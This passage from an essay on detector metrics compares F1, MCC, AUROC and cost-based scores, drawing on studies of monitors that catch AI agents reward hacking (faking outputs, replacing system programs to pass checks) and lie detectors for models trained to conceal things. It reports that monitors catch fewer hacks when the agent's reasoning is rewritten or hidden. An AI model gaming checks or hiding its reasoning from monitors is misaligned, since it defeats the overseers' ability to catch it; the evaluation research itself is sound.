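These gains make F1 easier to compare across test sets, but they still give a low score to a selective detector that F1 undervalues. A detector that flags 20 of the 100 transcripts, all correctly, has a precision gain of 1. But its recall of 0.29 is below the base rate of 0.70, so its recall gain is −4.83 and its F1 gain is −1.92, even though its J is a respectable 0.29.

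The other repair, calibrated F1, comes from Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*. It recalculates F1 as if the test set had a stated base rate π₀, by giving false positives more or less weight. In terms of the detector's rates, the formula is

calibrated F1 = 2t / (1 + t + f × (1 − π₀) / π₀)

The score no longer depends on the test set's base rate, so it stays the same if researchers add more negatives of the same kind. But always-detect still scores 2π₀ / (1 + π₀), and the choice of π₀ can change which detector scores highest.

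| Stated base rate π₀ | Finley | Monitor | Always-detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

At a stated base rate of 0.7, Finley's skilful forecasts score below always-detect.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, needed a score comparable across hundreds of topics. They were matching features inside a language model to the tags that users put on forum posts, and F1 is higher for a common tag than for a rare one when the match is equally good. After some tuning, they settled on a π₀ of 0.001, since 0.5, which they had expected to be the natural choice, worked badly. At 0.001, a detector that finds every positive with a false-alarm rate of only 1% scores 0.17. They suspect the strict setting helped because users often leave out tags for topics that a post mentions only briefly.

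They also found that the score is unstable when a label has few positives, and they dropped any tag with fewer than 50 positives. The score is also unstable when there are few negatives. If a detector catches 63 of the 70 violations and raises no false alarms on the 30 clean transcripts, its calibrated F1 at a π₀ of 0.01 is 0.95. One false alarm lowers it to 0.35, because the calibration counts each false alarm 231 times.

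### Should one score replace the rest?

Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, recommend MCC because it is high only when a detector does well on all four counts, whereas accuracy and F1 can look inflated on unbalanced sets. Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, also prefer MCC to J, which they call bookmaker informedness.

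But MCC also changes with the base rate. The table below shows how one detector, with a detection rate of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05, scores on four test sets.

| Base rate | J | MCC | Kappa | F1 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.89 | 0.99 |

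The square of MCC equals J multiplied by a second difference, the precision minus the share of unflagged cases that are positive. At a base rate of 0.01, only 14% of the flagged cases are positive, which lowers MCC. At 0.9, nearly all the flagged cases are positive, but so are 65% of the unflagged cases, which also lowers MCC.

Whether this is a defect depends on where the base rate came from. If the test set is a fair sample of the cases the detector will meet, a drop in the score when most alarms are false is important information for the user, and J would not show it. But researchers often choose the class sizes themselves, as Deshmukh and colleagues did for VendorBench-100, where they rank detectors by MCC. MCC can still compare detectors on that set, but comparing MCC across sets confounds differences between detectors with differences in class sizes, so J is safer for that comparison.

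Chicco and Jurman (2023) go further in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC*, proposing MCC as the standard score in place of AUROC. But MCC measures a detector's performance at a single threshold, and that threshold may be the only thing wrong with the detector. For example, on the hijacking attempts in Guo and colleagues' tests, Jev's MCC would have been low, as its F1 was, but its AUROC showed that a different threshold would help.

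Among scores that don't need a threshold, many researchers prefer precision-recall area to AUROC when positives are rare. But McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that precision-recall area is not generally better on unbalanced data.

AUROC and precision-recall area weight ranking mistakes differently. Suppose 10 of 1,000 cases are positive and a detector ranks a negative just above a positive. Swapping the two raises AUROC by 0.0001 wherever they are in the ranking. The swap raises precision-recall area by 0.05 if they are the top two cases, but by only 0.0001 if they are in places 100 and 101 and the other nine positives rank higher.

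Extra weight at the top of the list suits a team that can read only the most suspicious transcripts. But McDermott and colleagues warn that this weighting can make precision-recall area favour improvements for groups in which positives are more common. If coding agents break rules far more often than writing agents, coding transcripts will tend to fill the top of the list. A developer who tunes a monitor for precision-recall area may then improve it for coding and neglect writing, even if the writing agents' violations are just as serious.

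No score in this dispute is best for every purpose, and I'd distrust any table that prints only one of them, however well chosen.

### AUROC of 0.92 with 44% of the hacks caught

A monitor can have an AUROC far above 0.5 and still miss most of what it should catch. In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) collected 3,632 runs in which AI agents cheated to pass the automatic checks on 331 command-line tasks, for example by faking the expected output or replacing system programs. The researchers had told the agents to look for such exploits. They had GPT-5.4 rate how suspicious each run was from 0 to 1, and compared the ratings with those for 2,352 legitimate runs.

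They showed the monitor three versions of each hack. One included the agent's full reasoning, another had the reasoning rewritten to remove open mentions of hacking, and the third contained only the agent's tool calls and their results.

| What the monitor saw of each hack | AUROC | Hacks caught at a 5% false-alarm rate | F1 at that threshold (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning and tool calls | 0.968 | 82% | 0.89 |
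| Rewritten reasoning and tool calls | 0.947 | 62% | 0.75 |
| Tool calls and results only | 0.917 | 44% | 0.60 |
| Flagging 5% at random | 0.5 | 5% | 0.09 |
| Always-detect | 0.5 | cannot meet the limit | 0.76 |

Between the first and third rows, AUROC drops by 0.05, while the share of hacks caught at a 5% false-alarm rate falls by nearly half. AUROC is the average detection rate over all false-alarm rates from 0% to 100%, so the range below 5% contributes at most 0.05 to it. In the third row, the monitor's detection rate averages at least 94% over false-alarm rates above 5%, but that average includes rates few people would accept, such as flagging half of all honest work.

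A detector with an AUROC of 0.95 can still miss every positive at any false-alarm rate below 5%. If it ranks 5% of the negatives above every positive and the other 95% below, its AUROC is 0.95, but it can't flag any positives without first flagging that 5% of the negatives.

The false-alarm limit matters more than F1 for these monitors. The monitor given only tool calls and results has a much lower F1 than always-detect, but it catches almost nine times as many hacks as random flagging does with the same number of false alarms.

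The drop is harder to interpret because the legitimate runs may have kept their commentary when it was removed from the hacks. Their average suspicion score is 0.1777 in all three comparisons, which suggests that the researchers scored them once, with their reasoning intact. Removing the commentary from both would be a fairer test, and it could make the drop larger or smaller.

### What recent monitor studies report

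In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) report the miss rate (1 − t) and the false-alarm rate separately. They tested 22 language models as monitors on 1,505 examples of misbehaviour by AI systems, each paired with a harmless response to the same task. Models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms, with a correlation of −0.54.

The pair of rates is a good choice because readers can calculate every other threshold-based score from it when the set is balanced. The table below shows the rates for Qwen3-8B on code written to exploit loopholes in a task, with J, MCC and F1 calculated from them. Yang and colleagues tested the model without extra training and after training on other kinds of misbehaviour.

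| Training | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | J | MCC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.433 | 0.466 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.558 |
| Insecure code | 0.899 | 0.010 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.182 |
| Unsafe answers to questions | 0.443 | 0.191 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.637 |
| Flattery and bias in answers | 0.152 | 0.790 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.643 |
| Always-detect | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.667 |
| Never-detect | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

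The monitor trained on flattery and bias has the highest F1 of the four, though it flags 79% of the harmless code and has the lowest J. The monitor trained on unsafe answers has nearly the same F1 with a quarter as many false alarms. J and MCC are highest for the same monitor but order the first two rows differently. The monitor trained on insecure code catches only 10% of the exploits, but 91% of its flags are correct, compared with 55% for the untrained model, and this raises its MCC.

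The same calculation helps when comparing prompts. When the researchers asked GPT-4o-mini to quote evidence for its verdicts, its overall miss rate fell from 0.36 to 0.25, but its false-alarm rate rose from 0.32 to 0.50. Its F1 rose from 0.65 to 0.67, which is always-detect's score on this balanced benchmark, while its J fell from 0.32 to 0.25. The same prompt did improve Qwen3-14B, lowering both of its error rates.

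In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) report balanced accuracy because it gives lies and honest answers equal weight, whatever their proportions in the test set. They tested four lie detectors on 13 models that they had trained to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender. One detector, the Apollo probe, is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Its median balanced accuracy on these models was 0.52, close to a blind detector's 0.5, but its median AUROC was 0.75.

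A gap like this suggests a badly placed threshold. Cooney and colleagues set the threshold so that the probe flagged 1% of ordinary chatbot answers from a different dataset, and that setting seems to have transferred poorly. Readers can't tell from the balanced accuracy alone whether the probe flagged too much or too little, because a detection rate of 4% with no false alarms gives 0.52, and so does a detection rate of 100% with a false-alarm rate of 96%. The study also plots the detection rate, t, so readers can calculate the false-alarm rate as t + 1 − 2 × balanced accuracy.

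The threshold can also change a headline result. An earlier study reported that the Apollo probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a 1% false-alarm rate. Cooney and colleagues found that the released code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), pooled over all responses. But the probe scores a response by averaging over its tokens. When they set the threshold from these whole-response scores, the detection rate fell to 73.2%. The original threshold must therefore have been too low, so the real false-alarm rate on ordinary responses must have been above 1%.

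McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, report both AUROC and the detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate. Their probes detect conversations in which an AI system's answer could cause serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. The probes averaged an AUROC above 0.91 over six datasets, but at a 1% false-alarm rate the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes cases and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that the probes shouldn't be used alone where a false alarm affects a user, but could work as a first filter that takes little compute, at false-alarm rates of 20–40%.

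F1 would undervalue this probe too. On these balanced test sets it would score 0.60, against 0.67 for always-detect.

A 1% limit on the false-alarm rate requires many negatives. The smallest of the six test sets has 86 cases, 43 of them negative. One false alarm there is a rate of 2.3%, so the detection rate at the 1% limit is the detection rate with no false alarms, and the highest-scoring negative alone sets the threshold.

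### Do these scores make the trivial rows unnecessary?

Blind detectors always get 0.5 on balanced accuracy and AUROC and 0 on J and kappa, so printing their rows for these scores mostly wastes space. Readers who know the scores learn nothing from a row of constants, and a note in the caption is enough for everyone else. Without that note, a newcomer could easily think a balanced accuracy of 0.54 means the detector has some practical value.

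MCC needs slightly more care because its reference score of 0 is a convention for always-detect and only an average for random flagging. Someone who flags 99 of the 100 transcripts and leaves out one at random has a 30% chance of leaving out a clean one. If that happens, the MCC is 0.154, above the monitor's 0.150, while J is 0.033, below the monitor's 0.071. But even on J, flagging 95 transcripts at random would match or beat the monitor about one time in six, so a score above zero still needs a confidence interval.

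The objection fails for precision-recall area, where the reference score is the base rate and changes with every test set. It also fails for calibrated F1, where the reference depends on the π₀ the researchers chose. For F1 gain, readers may well assume that the reference is 0, but always-detect gets 0.5. The area under the gain curve does have a reference of 0, so a paper should state which of the two it reports.

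Miss rate and false-alarm rate need no reference when they are reported together. A leaderboard sorted by miss rate would put always-detect at the top with a score of 0, and one sorted by false-alarm rate would do the same for never-detect. Including both rows shows that neither ranking means much alone. For detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate, the useful reference is random flagging, whose detection rate equals its false-alarm rate. Always-detect exceeds the fixed rate, and never-detect stays within it but detects nothing.

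Most studies that adopt one of these scores still report accuracy, precision, recall and F1, and readers will compare detectors on those columns whatever the authors recommend. In the table for Qwen3-8B, J and MCC show which monitor is best, but only the always-detect row shows that all four monitors have a lower F1 than a detector that never reads the code.

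## Setting the cost of a false alarm against the cost of a miss

Whether a detector is worth using depends on how much harm each kind of error does. It makes sense to flag a lot when a false alarm wastes two minutes of a reviewer's time and a miss lets a security breach through, but not when a false alarm gets an innocent student expelled.

Expected cost combines a detector's two error rates with the price of each error:

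expected cost per case = (cost of a miss) × π(1 − t) + (cost of a false alarm) × (1 − π)f

Never-detect misses every positive and raises no false alarms, so its average cost per case is π times the cost of a miss. Always-detect has an average cost of (1 − π) times the cost of a false alarm. The costs of a miss and a false alarm affect which detector has the lowest average cost only through their ratio, so it is simplest to set the cost of a false alarm to 1 and the cost of a miss to c, the cost ratio.

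The formula assigns no cost to correct verdicts. If handling a true alarm also takes time or money, the cost of a miss should be the harm it does minus the cost of handling a true alarm.

Suppose a monitor has a detection rate of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05, and 2% of 10,000 transcripts contain a violation. It catches 160 of the 200 violations, misses 40, and flags 490 of the 9,800 clean transcripts. At a cost ratio of 100, where one miss counts as much as 100 false alarms, the misses cost 4,000 and the false alarms cost 490, for a total of 4,490.

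| Cost ratio | Detector | Never-detect | Always-detect | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 530 | 200 | 9,800 | never-detect |
| 10 | 890 | 2,000 | 9,800 | detector |
| 100 | 4,490 | 20,000 | 9,800 | detector |
| 500 | 20,490 | 100,000 | 9,800 | always-detect |

### The range of cost ratios in which a detector is useful

A detector is better than never-detect if the misses it prevents outweigh the false alarms it raises, which means cπt > (1 − π)f. It is better than always-detect if the false alarms it avoids outweigh the misses it allows, which means (1 − π)(1 − f) > cπ(1 − t).

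Let R be the cost of always-detect divided by the cost of never-detect, which is (1 − π) / (πc). The two conditions then become

t / f > R

(1 − t) / (1 − f) < R

For the detector in the example, t / f is 16 and (1 − t) / (1 − f) is 0.21. R is 49 divided by the cost ratio, so the detector beats both trivial detectors at cost ratios between 3.1 and 233. Never-detect is better below that range, and always-detect is better above it.

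The four counts give the same limits. The cost ratio must be greater than FP / TP (here 490 / 160) and less than TN / FN (here 9,310 / 40). Readers can therefore work out the useful range of most published detectors, but that range applies only where positives are as common as in the test set.

| Detector | Lower limit (FP / TP) | Upper limit (TN / FN) |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor in the opening example | 0.40 | 1.5 |
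| Finley's tornado forecasts | 2.6 | 117 |
| Llama 8B, two-action prompt | 1.8 | 20 |
| Gemini, effect prompt | 0.11 | 8.6 |
| GLM-5.2 on faked images | 0.30 | 0 (no useful range) |

The monitor in the opening example is worth using only if a miss is between 0.4 and 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm. If a missed violation is worse than that, reviewers should read all 100 transcripts. Finley's forecasts are useful if a missed tornado is between 2.6 and 117 times as bad as a needless warning, which seems likely.

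A detector has a useful range whenever its detection rate is higher than its false-alarm rate. The upper limit of that range divided by the lower limit is TP × TN / (FP × FN), known as the odds ratio. It is about 4 for the opening monitor, 45 for Finley and 76 for the detector in the worked example. Unlike the limits, this ratio doesn't depend on the base rate.

The cost ratio can also change which of two real detectors is better. In Kezendirane's reward-hacking test, Llama with the two-action prompt missed 1 exploit and raised 24 false alarms, while Gemini with the effect prompt missed 5 and raised 1. Gemini has the higher F1, at 0.75 against 0.51, but Llama is cheaper if a missed exploit costs more than 5.75 false alarms. (With only 14 exploits in the test, that figure is very rough.)

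When a detector gives probabilities, the cost ratio c determines the best threshold. Flagging a case with probability p of being positive costs 1 − p on average, and letting it pass costs cp, so the best rule is to flag it when p is greater than 1 / (1 + c). At a cost ratio of 100, that threshold is about 1%. It doesn't depend on the rest of the batch, unlike the threshold that maximizes F1.

### The costs that common scores assume

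Accuracy weights every error equally, which implies a cost ratio of 1. Balanced accuracy gives the miss rate and the false-alarm rate equal weight, whatever the class sizes, which implies a cost ratio of (1 − π) / π. That ratio is 49 at a base rate of 0.02. It is only 0.43 on the 100 transcripts in the opening example, where 70% are positive, so a false alarm there counts more than twice as much as a miss. Choosing balanced accuracy to protect against missed violations would have the opposite effect on those transcripts.

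In F1, the weight of a miss relative to a false alarm depends on the score itself. Catching one more positive adds 2 to the numerator and 1 to the denominator, while each extra false alarm adds 1 to the denominator. One more detection therefore offsets 2 / F1 − 1 extra false alarms.

| F1 | Cost ratio it assumes |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19 |
| 0.25 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1 |

As a detector improves, F1 gives a miss less and less weight relative to a false alarm, although the harm from a miss hasn't changed. F1 always gives a miss at least as much weight as a false alarm, so it can't reflect the priorities of someone who considers a false alarm worse.

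*Is F1 Score Suboptimal for Cybersecurity Models?* (2024) proposes a score with an explicit cost ratio, and criticizes F1 for treating all errors as equal. This is only partly right. Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, rewrites the measure in a way that clarifies the matter:

1 − F1 = (FN + FP) / (number of positives + number of flags)

The numerator counts both errors equally, but the denominator grows with every flag. If two detectors make the same number of errors, F1 is therefore higher for the one that flags more. Suppose 50 of 100 cases are positive. A detector with 20 misses and no false alarms has an F1 of 0.75, and one with 20 false alarms and no misses has an F1 of 0.83. Ferrer finds it odd to reward this, and suggests that anyone who cares more about misses should give them a higher cost directly.

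The three scores give different verdicts on the detector in the worked example:

| Score | Cost ratio assumed | Detector | Never-detect | Always-detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.947 | 0.980 | 0.020 |
| Balanced accuracy | 49 | 0.875 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| F1 | 4.3 at the detector's own F1 | 0.376 | 0 | 0.039 |

F1 can also rank two detectors in the wrong order for the user's costs. Suppose a more cautious detector catches 100 of the 200 violations and raises 20 false alarms. Its F1 is 0.625, far above the first detector's 0.376. But at a cost ratio of 100, its total cost is 10,020, more than twice the first detector's and slightly more than that of flagging everything. Its cost is lower than the first detector's only if a miss costs less than about 7.8 times as much as a false alarm.

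### Detection cost in speaker recognition and topic detection

Some fields have long built the trivial detectors into their main score. In speaker recognition, a system hears a recording and decides whether a particular person is speaking. NIST (2018), the US standards agency, scores systems by expected cost in its regular evaluations, then divides by the cost of always accepting or always rejecting the speaker, whichever is lower:

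normalised cost = expected cost / min(cost of never-detect, cost of always-detect)

A normalised cost below 1 means that the system beats both trivial detectors. When never-detect is the cheaper of the two, the formula simplifies to

normalised cost = (1 − t) + R × f

The agency writes β for R. It gives both errors the same weight and assumes that the person is speaking in 1% or 0.5% of telephone recordings and 5% of video soundtracks, so R is 99, 199 or 19 respectively. These values set a strict standard. At the 1% setting, a system with a detection rate of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05 would score 0.20 + 99 × 0.05, or 5.15, while rejecting every recording would score 1 (lower is better). At the same detection rate, the system would need a false-alarm rate below 0.8% to beat rejecting everything.

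Participants submit a score for each recording (the logarithm of a likelihood ratio), and NIST applies the threshold that suits the stated costs. It also calculates the cost each system would have had at its best threshold. The difference between the two is the cost added by a badly placed threshold. As Ferrer notes, a system at its best threshold never has a normalised cost above 1, because the extreme thresholds reproduce the trivial detectors. A value above 1 at the chosen threshold therefore means that the decision step went wrong, even if the scores are good.

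The method has stayed in use. *The 2021 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (2022) averages the normalised cost at assumed shares of 1% and 5%. *The VOiCES from a Distance Challenge 2019 Evaluation Plan* (2019), which covers speech recorded by distant microphones, also divides a system's cost by that of a naive system that always gives whichever single answer has the lower expected cost.

The two costs are easy to mix up. *A Human-Centered Risk Evaluation of Biometric Systems Using Conjoint Analysis* (2024) describes the cost of a miss as the cost of a false acceptance, although a miss in these evaluations is a false rejection. The mistake is harmless when the two costs are equal, but it would be serious at a cost ratio of 100.

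The agency also used expected cost for finding news stories on a given topic. Fiscus, Doddington and colleagues (1999) report in *NIST's 1998 Topic Detection and Tracking Evaluation (TDT2)* the results of eight systems that tracked topics through newspaper and broadcast stories. They set the cost of a miss and of a false alarm at 1 each and assumed that 2% of stories were on topic. The best system had an expected cost of 0.0056 per story and the worst 0.0445.

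Those numbers are hard to interpret without a reference cost, which the paper doesn't give. Never-detect would have a cost of 0.02, and dividing by that gives normalised costs from 0.28 to 2.2. At least one system therefore had more than twice the cost of never-detect.

In later evaluations, a false alarm cost a tenth as much as a miss. *A Critical Examination of TDT's Cost Function* (Manmatha, Feng and Allan, 2002) gives the formula as 0.02 × miss rate + 0.098 × false-alarm rate. Never-detect scores 0.02 on this formula because it misses every target and raises no false alarms. Dividing the formula by 0.02 gives the miss rate plus 4.9 times the false-alarm rate.

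They object to using the same 2% for every topic. In one of the collections, the average topic made up 0.2% of stories, and the share varied widely between topics. For a topic with a 0.2% share, using 2% in the formula counts a miss as about 102 false alarms instead of the stated 10. With each topic's real share in the formula, the best threshold for every topic is a probability of 1/11, which is 1 / (1 + c) for a cost ratio c of 10.

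### The economic value of a weather forecast

Weather forecasters make the same comparison from the point of view of someone using the forecast. In *Predictability and economic value*, Richardson considers someone who can pay C to protect against possible bad weather, for example by gritting a road before ice. If they don't pay and the bad weather comes, they lose L.

| | Event occurs | Event doesn't occur |
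|---|---|---|
| Protects | C | C |
| Doesn't protect | L | 0 |

Without a forecast, the user can protect every time or never, whichever is cheaper. With a perfect forecast, the user protects only when the event is coming. The economic value of a real forecast is the share of the possible saving that it achieves:

V = (cheaper trivial expense − expense with the forecast) / (cheaper trivial expense − expense with a perfect forecast)

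V is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for the cheaper of the two trivial strategies. If V is negative, the user should go back to that strategy, as ECMWF, the European weather-forecasting centre, advises.

A false alarm costs C in this model. A miss costs L, but a hit would still have cost C, so a miss adds L − C, and the ratio of miss cost to false-alarm cost is (L − C) / C. Subtracting the expense of a perfect forecast from the other expenses leaves only the cost of errors, so V equals 1 minus the normalised cost used in speaker recognition.

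Richardson lists ratios of C to L from studies of real decisions. Converted to cost ratios, they are:

| Decision | C / L | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Drying raisins | 0.03 | 32 |
| Protecting orchards | 0.02 to 0.05 | 19 to 49 |
| Loading extra aircraft fuel | 0.01 to 0.12 | 7 to 99 |
| Gritting roads in winter | 0.125 | 7 |

One of the centre's yes/no forecasts, for more than a millimetre of rain five days ahead, had value only for users with a C / L between about 0.2 and 0.6, or a cost ratio between about 0.7 and 4. Users with any of the cost ratios in the table would have done better to protect against such rain every day. The centre's probability forecasts helped a much wider range of users, because each could act at a threshold that suited their own costs.

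V is highest when C / L equals the base rate, where always protecting and never protecting cost the same. At that point, V equals Youden's J, t − f. A detector with a J of 0.75 therefore achieves 75% of the possible saving for users whose C / L equals the base rate, and less for everyone else.

Curves that assume the best threshold for each user show potential value. CAWCR warns that the actual value may be lower, since users have to choose their thresholds from past forecasts, which may be too few or made under different conditions.

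### Net benefit and decision curves in medicine

In medicine, the trivial detectors correspond to treating everyone and treating no one, and both are often reasonable policies. Vickers and Elkin introduced a way of comparing a diagnostic test or prediction model with them in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). It uses the net benefit:

net benefit = πt − (1 − π)f × w

Here w is the number of true positives needed to offset one false positive, so it equals 1 divided by the cost ratio. Treating no one has a net benefit of 0, and treating everyone has a net benefit of π − (1 − π)w.

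The formula is older than the method. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* attributes it to Peirce, who also devised a score for Finley's forecasts.

Doctors can express how much worse a miss is than a false alarm as a threshold probability, the lowest risk of disease at which they would intervene. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one high-grade prostate cancer. The threshold is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, so the doctor considers a missed cancer nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

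They imagine a test with a detection rate of 40% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, used on a group of men, 10% of whom have such a cancer. The net benefits below are calculated from those rates.

| Threshold probability | Cost ratio | Test | Biopsy everyone | Biopsy no one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49 | 0.038 | 0.082 | 0 |
| 5% | 19 | 0.035 | 0.053 | 0 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.030 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 4 | 0.018 | −0.125 | 0 |

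A net benefit of 0.030 is equivalent to finding 3 cancers per 100 men with no unnecessary biopsies. The test has a higher net benefit than biopsying every man or biopsying none at risk thresholds from about 7% to 31%. A patient so worried about cancer that he would accept a biopsy at a 5% risk is better off skipping the test and having the biopsy.

A decision curve plots net benefit against threshold probability, with one line for each test or model and one for each trivial policy. Vickers and colleagues advise choosing a reasonable range of thresholds first, then checking whether the model has the highest net benefit across that range. They warn against the common mistake of finding the thresholds where the model does well and then recommending them to patients. If the best choice changes within the range, they would call the model's benefit unproven or say it applies only to people with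 particular preferences.

The comparison can show that a model with a respectable AUROC is harmful. Dividing all of a model's predicted risks by ten leaves its AUROC unchanged, but a patient with a true risk of 40% would be told it was 4% and would probably decline a biopsy. Vickers and colleagues mention a published prostate model that underestimated the risk and therefore did worse than giving every man in the group a biopsy.

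Medical papers now often report both references, treating everyone and treating no one. *Development and validation of a predictive model for short-term symptom relief*, a study of organophosphate poisoning, tested its model on 42 patients. At a threshold of 20%, the net benefit was 0.214 for the model, 0.137 for treating everyone and 0 for treating no one. The model's 95% interval, 0.077 to 0.357, includes the value for treating everyone. As with F1, the relevant interval is for the difference between the two net benefits, calculated on the same patients.

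In *Machine Learning Stratification of Periodontal and Cerebrovascular Disease Status*, a model generally beat treating everyone but had little advantage over treating no one at several thresholds. The model would have looked successful if the paper had plotted its curve without the line for treating no one. The paper says its results don't establish clinical usefulness.

### Cost curves

Drummond and Holte (2005), in *Cost Curves*, designed a plot for researchers who know neither the prices nor the base rate in use. The horizontal axis combines the two:

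x = πc / (πc + 1 − π)

The value of x runs from 0, where only false alarms matter, to 1, where only misses matter. Speaker-recognition researchers call it the effective prior, and *t-DCF* (2018) notes that it can replace the base rate and both costs without changing how systems rank. With a base rate of 2% and a cost ratio of 100, x is 0.67, so detectors rank as they would with equal costs and a base rate of 67%.

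The vertical axis is the expected cost divided by the cost of getting every case wrong, which works out as

y = (1 − t)x + f(1 − x)

A detector's cost is a straight line from f on the left to 1 − t on the right. Never-detect is the rising diagonal, from 0 to 1, and always-detect is the falling diagonal, from 1 to 0. A detector is useful wherever its line is below both. The example detector's line runs from 0.05 to 0.20 and is below both diagonals for x between 0.06 and 0.83. A detector with an adjustable threshold has one line for each setting, and the lowest line at each x gives its lowest achievable cost.

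The diagonals make it easy to see when a detector does worse than a trivial one. Drummond and Holte approximately reproduced a 1999 experiment in which Domingos tested ways of adapting decision trees to unequal costs, using cost ratios of 1, 2, 5 and 10 on a set of sonar readings. Trees adapted by duplicating examples of one class beat both trivial classifiers only for x between 0.28 and 0.75, a range that excludes the ratios of 5 and 10. Readers could not easily notice this from the original presentation, and Drummond and Holte suspect that other published results have the same problem.

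### The same comparison on different scales

At a base rate of 2% and a cost ratio of 100, the detector in the worked example gets these scores:

| Measure | How to get it from the expected cost, E | Detector | Never-detect | Always-detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost per case, in false alarms | E | 0.449 | 2.000 | 0.980 |
| Normalised cost | E / cheaper trivial cost | 0.458 | 2.041 | 1 |
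| Economic value | 1 − normalised cost | 0.542 | −1.041 | 0 |
| Net benefit | π − E / c | 0.0155 | 0 | 0.0102 |
| Height on a cost curve | E / (πc + 1 − π) | 0.151 | 0.671 | 0.329 |

For a given base rate and cost ratio, all five measures rank detectors identically, so the choice between them depends mostly on which is easiest to read. Ferrer prefers normalised cost to net benefit because a single number shows whether a system beats the trivial ones, whereas a net benefit of 0.0155 has to be compared with the always-detect figure. But net benefit has a more concrete unit. The detector's net benefit is equivalent to finding 155 violations in 10,000 transcripts with no false alarms, compared with 102 for flagging everything.

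### Pricing a missed catastrophe or a wrongful accusation

*Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) strongly recommends expected cost for all classification tasks and advises against F-beta and MCC. One objection is that nobody knows the costs. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* uses net benefit, but says the profits and losses behind it are unknown in most applications and impossible to measure. The cost of missing an attack on a power grid or falsely accusing someone of fraud seems even harder to estimate than that of a biopsy.

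Anyone who acts on a detector's verdicts has already accepted some exchange of misses for false alarms. Vickers and colleagues point out that a predicted risk of 40% is useless to someone who can't say whether 40% is high enough to act on. Choosing a detector by accuracy or F1 also sets a cost ratio. Accuracy treats a miss as costing the same as a false alarm, and F1 treats it as costing 2 / F1 − 1 times as much, regardless of what these errors cost in a power grid or in fraud detection.

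A rough range for the cost ratio is often enough. The example detector beats both trivial detectors at any ratio from 3.1 to 233, so a team that puts the ratio somewhere between 20 and 150 can agree to use it without settling the exact figure. The team can get such a range by asking each member how many transcripts they would read, at most, to find one violation. An answer of 50 means a cost ratio of 49, because the other 49 transcripts are false alarms.

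Richardson describes another method, which doesn't require costs in money. The user compares a certain outcome, such as paying for protection, with a gamble between the best and the worst outcomes. The threshold is the probability at which the two seem equally good. If experts can say which cost ratios are more likely than others, researchers can also average the expected cost over those ratios, an idea Drummond and Holte credit to Adams and Hand.

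A buyer can sometimes reject a detector without knowing the cost of a false alarm or a miss. GLM-5.2, for example, doesn't beat both always-detect and never-detect at any ratio of the two costs.

Giving a range for the ratio doesn't always settle which option is better. If one reviewer puts the ratio at 50 and another at 1,000, the first should use the example detector and the second should flag everything. Estimates for catastrophes can easily differ by more than this factor of 20. At a ratio of 10,000, even a detector that caught 199 of the 200 violations with no false alarms would cost 10,000, compared with 9,800 for always-detect.

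That result may be no help to a team that can't read 10,000 transcripts. The expected cost assumes that the last false alarm costs the same as the first, but once the reviewers' time is limited, each extra false alarm takes the place of a transcript they should have read. Such a team would do better to compare how many violations each detector finds within the number of transcripts it can review. Detection rates at a fixed number of flags show this without requiring the team to set a cost for a miss.

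The formulas also work only for finite costs. If a miss is infinitely bad, any detector that ever misses does worse than always-detect, and if a wrongful accusation is infinitely bad, any detector that ever raises a false alarm does worse than never-detect. Someone who holds both views can't use expected cost to choose between always-detect and never-detect.

Another assumption is that every miss costs the same, which Holte and Drummond's *Cost-sensitive Classifier Evaluation using Cost Curves* states in a footnote. Suppose that 198 of the 200 violations cost as much as 10 false alarms each and the other two cost as much as 5,000 each, for an average of about 60. At that average, the example detector's 40 misses and 490 false alarms cost about 2,890. But if the misses include both of the 5,000-cost violations, the total is 10,870, which is more than the 9,800 for flagging everything. A study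 of rare and serious harms should therefore report detection rates by severity, even if the worst category has only a few cases.

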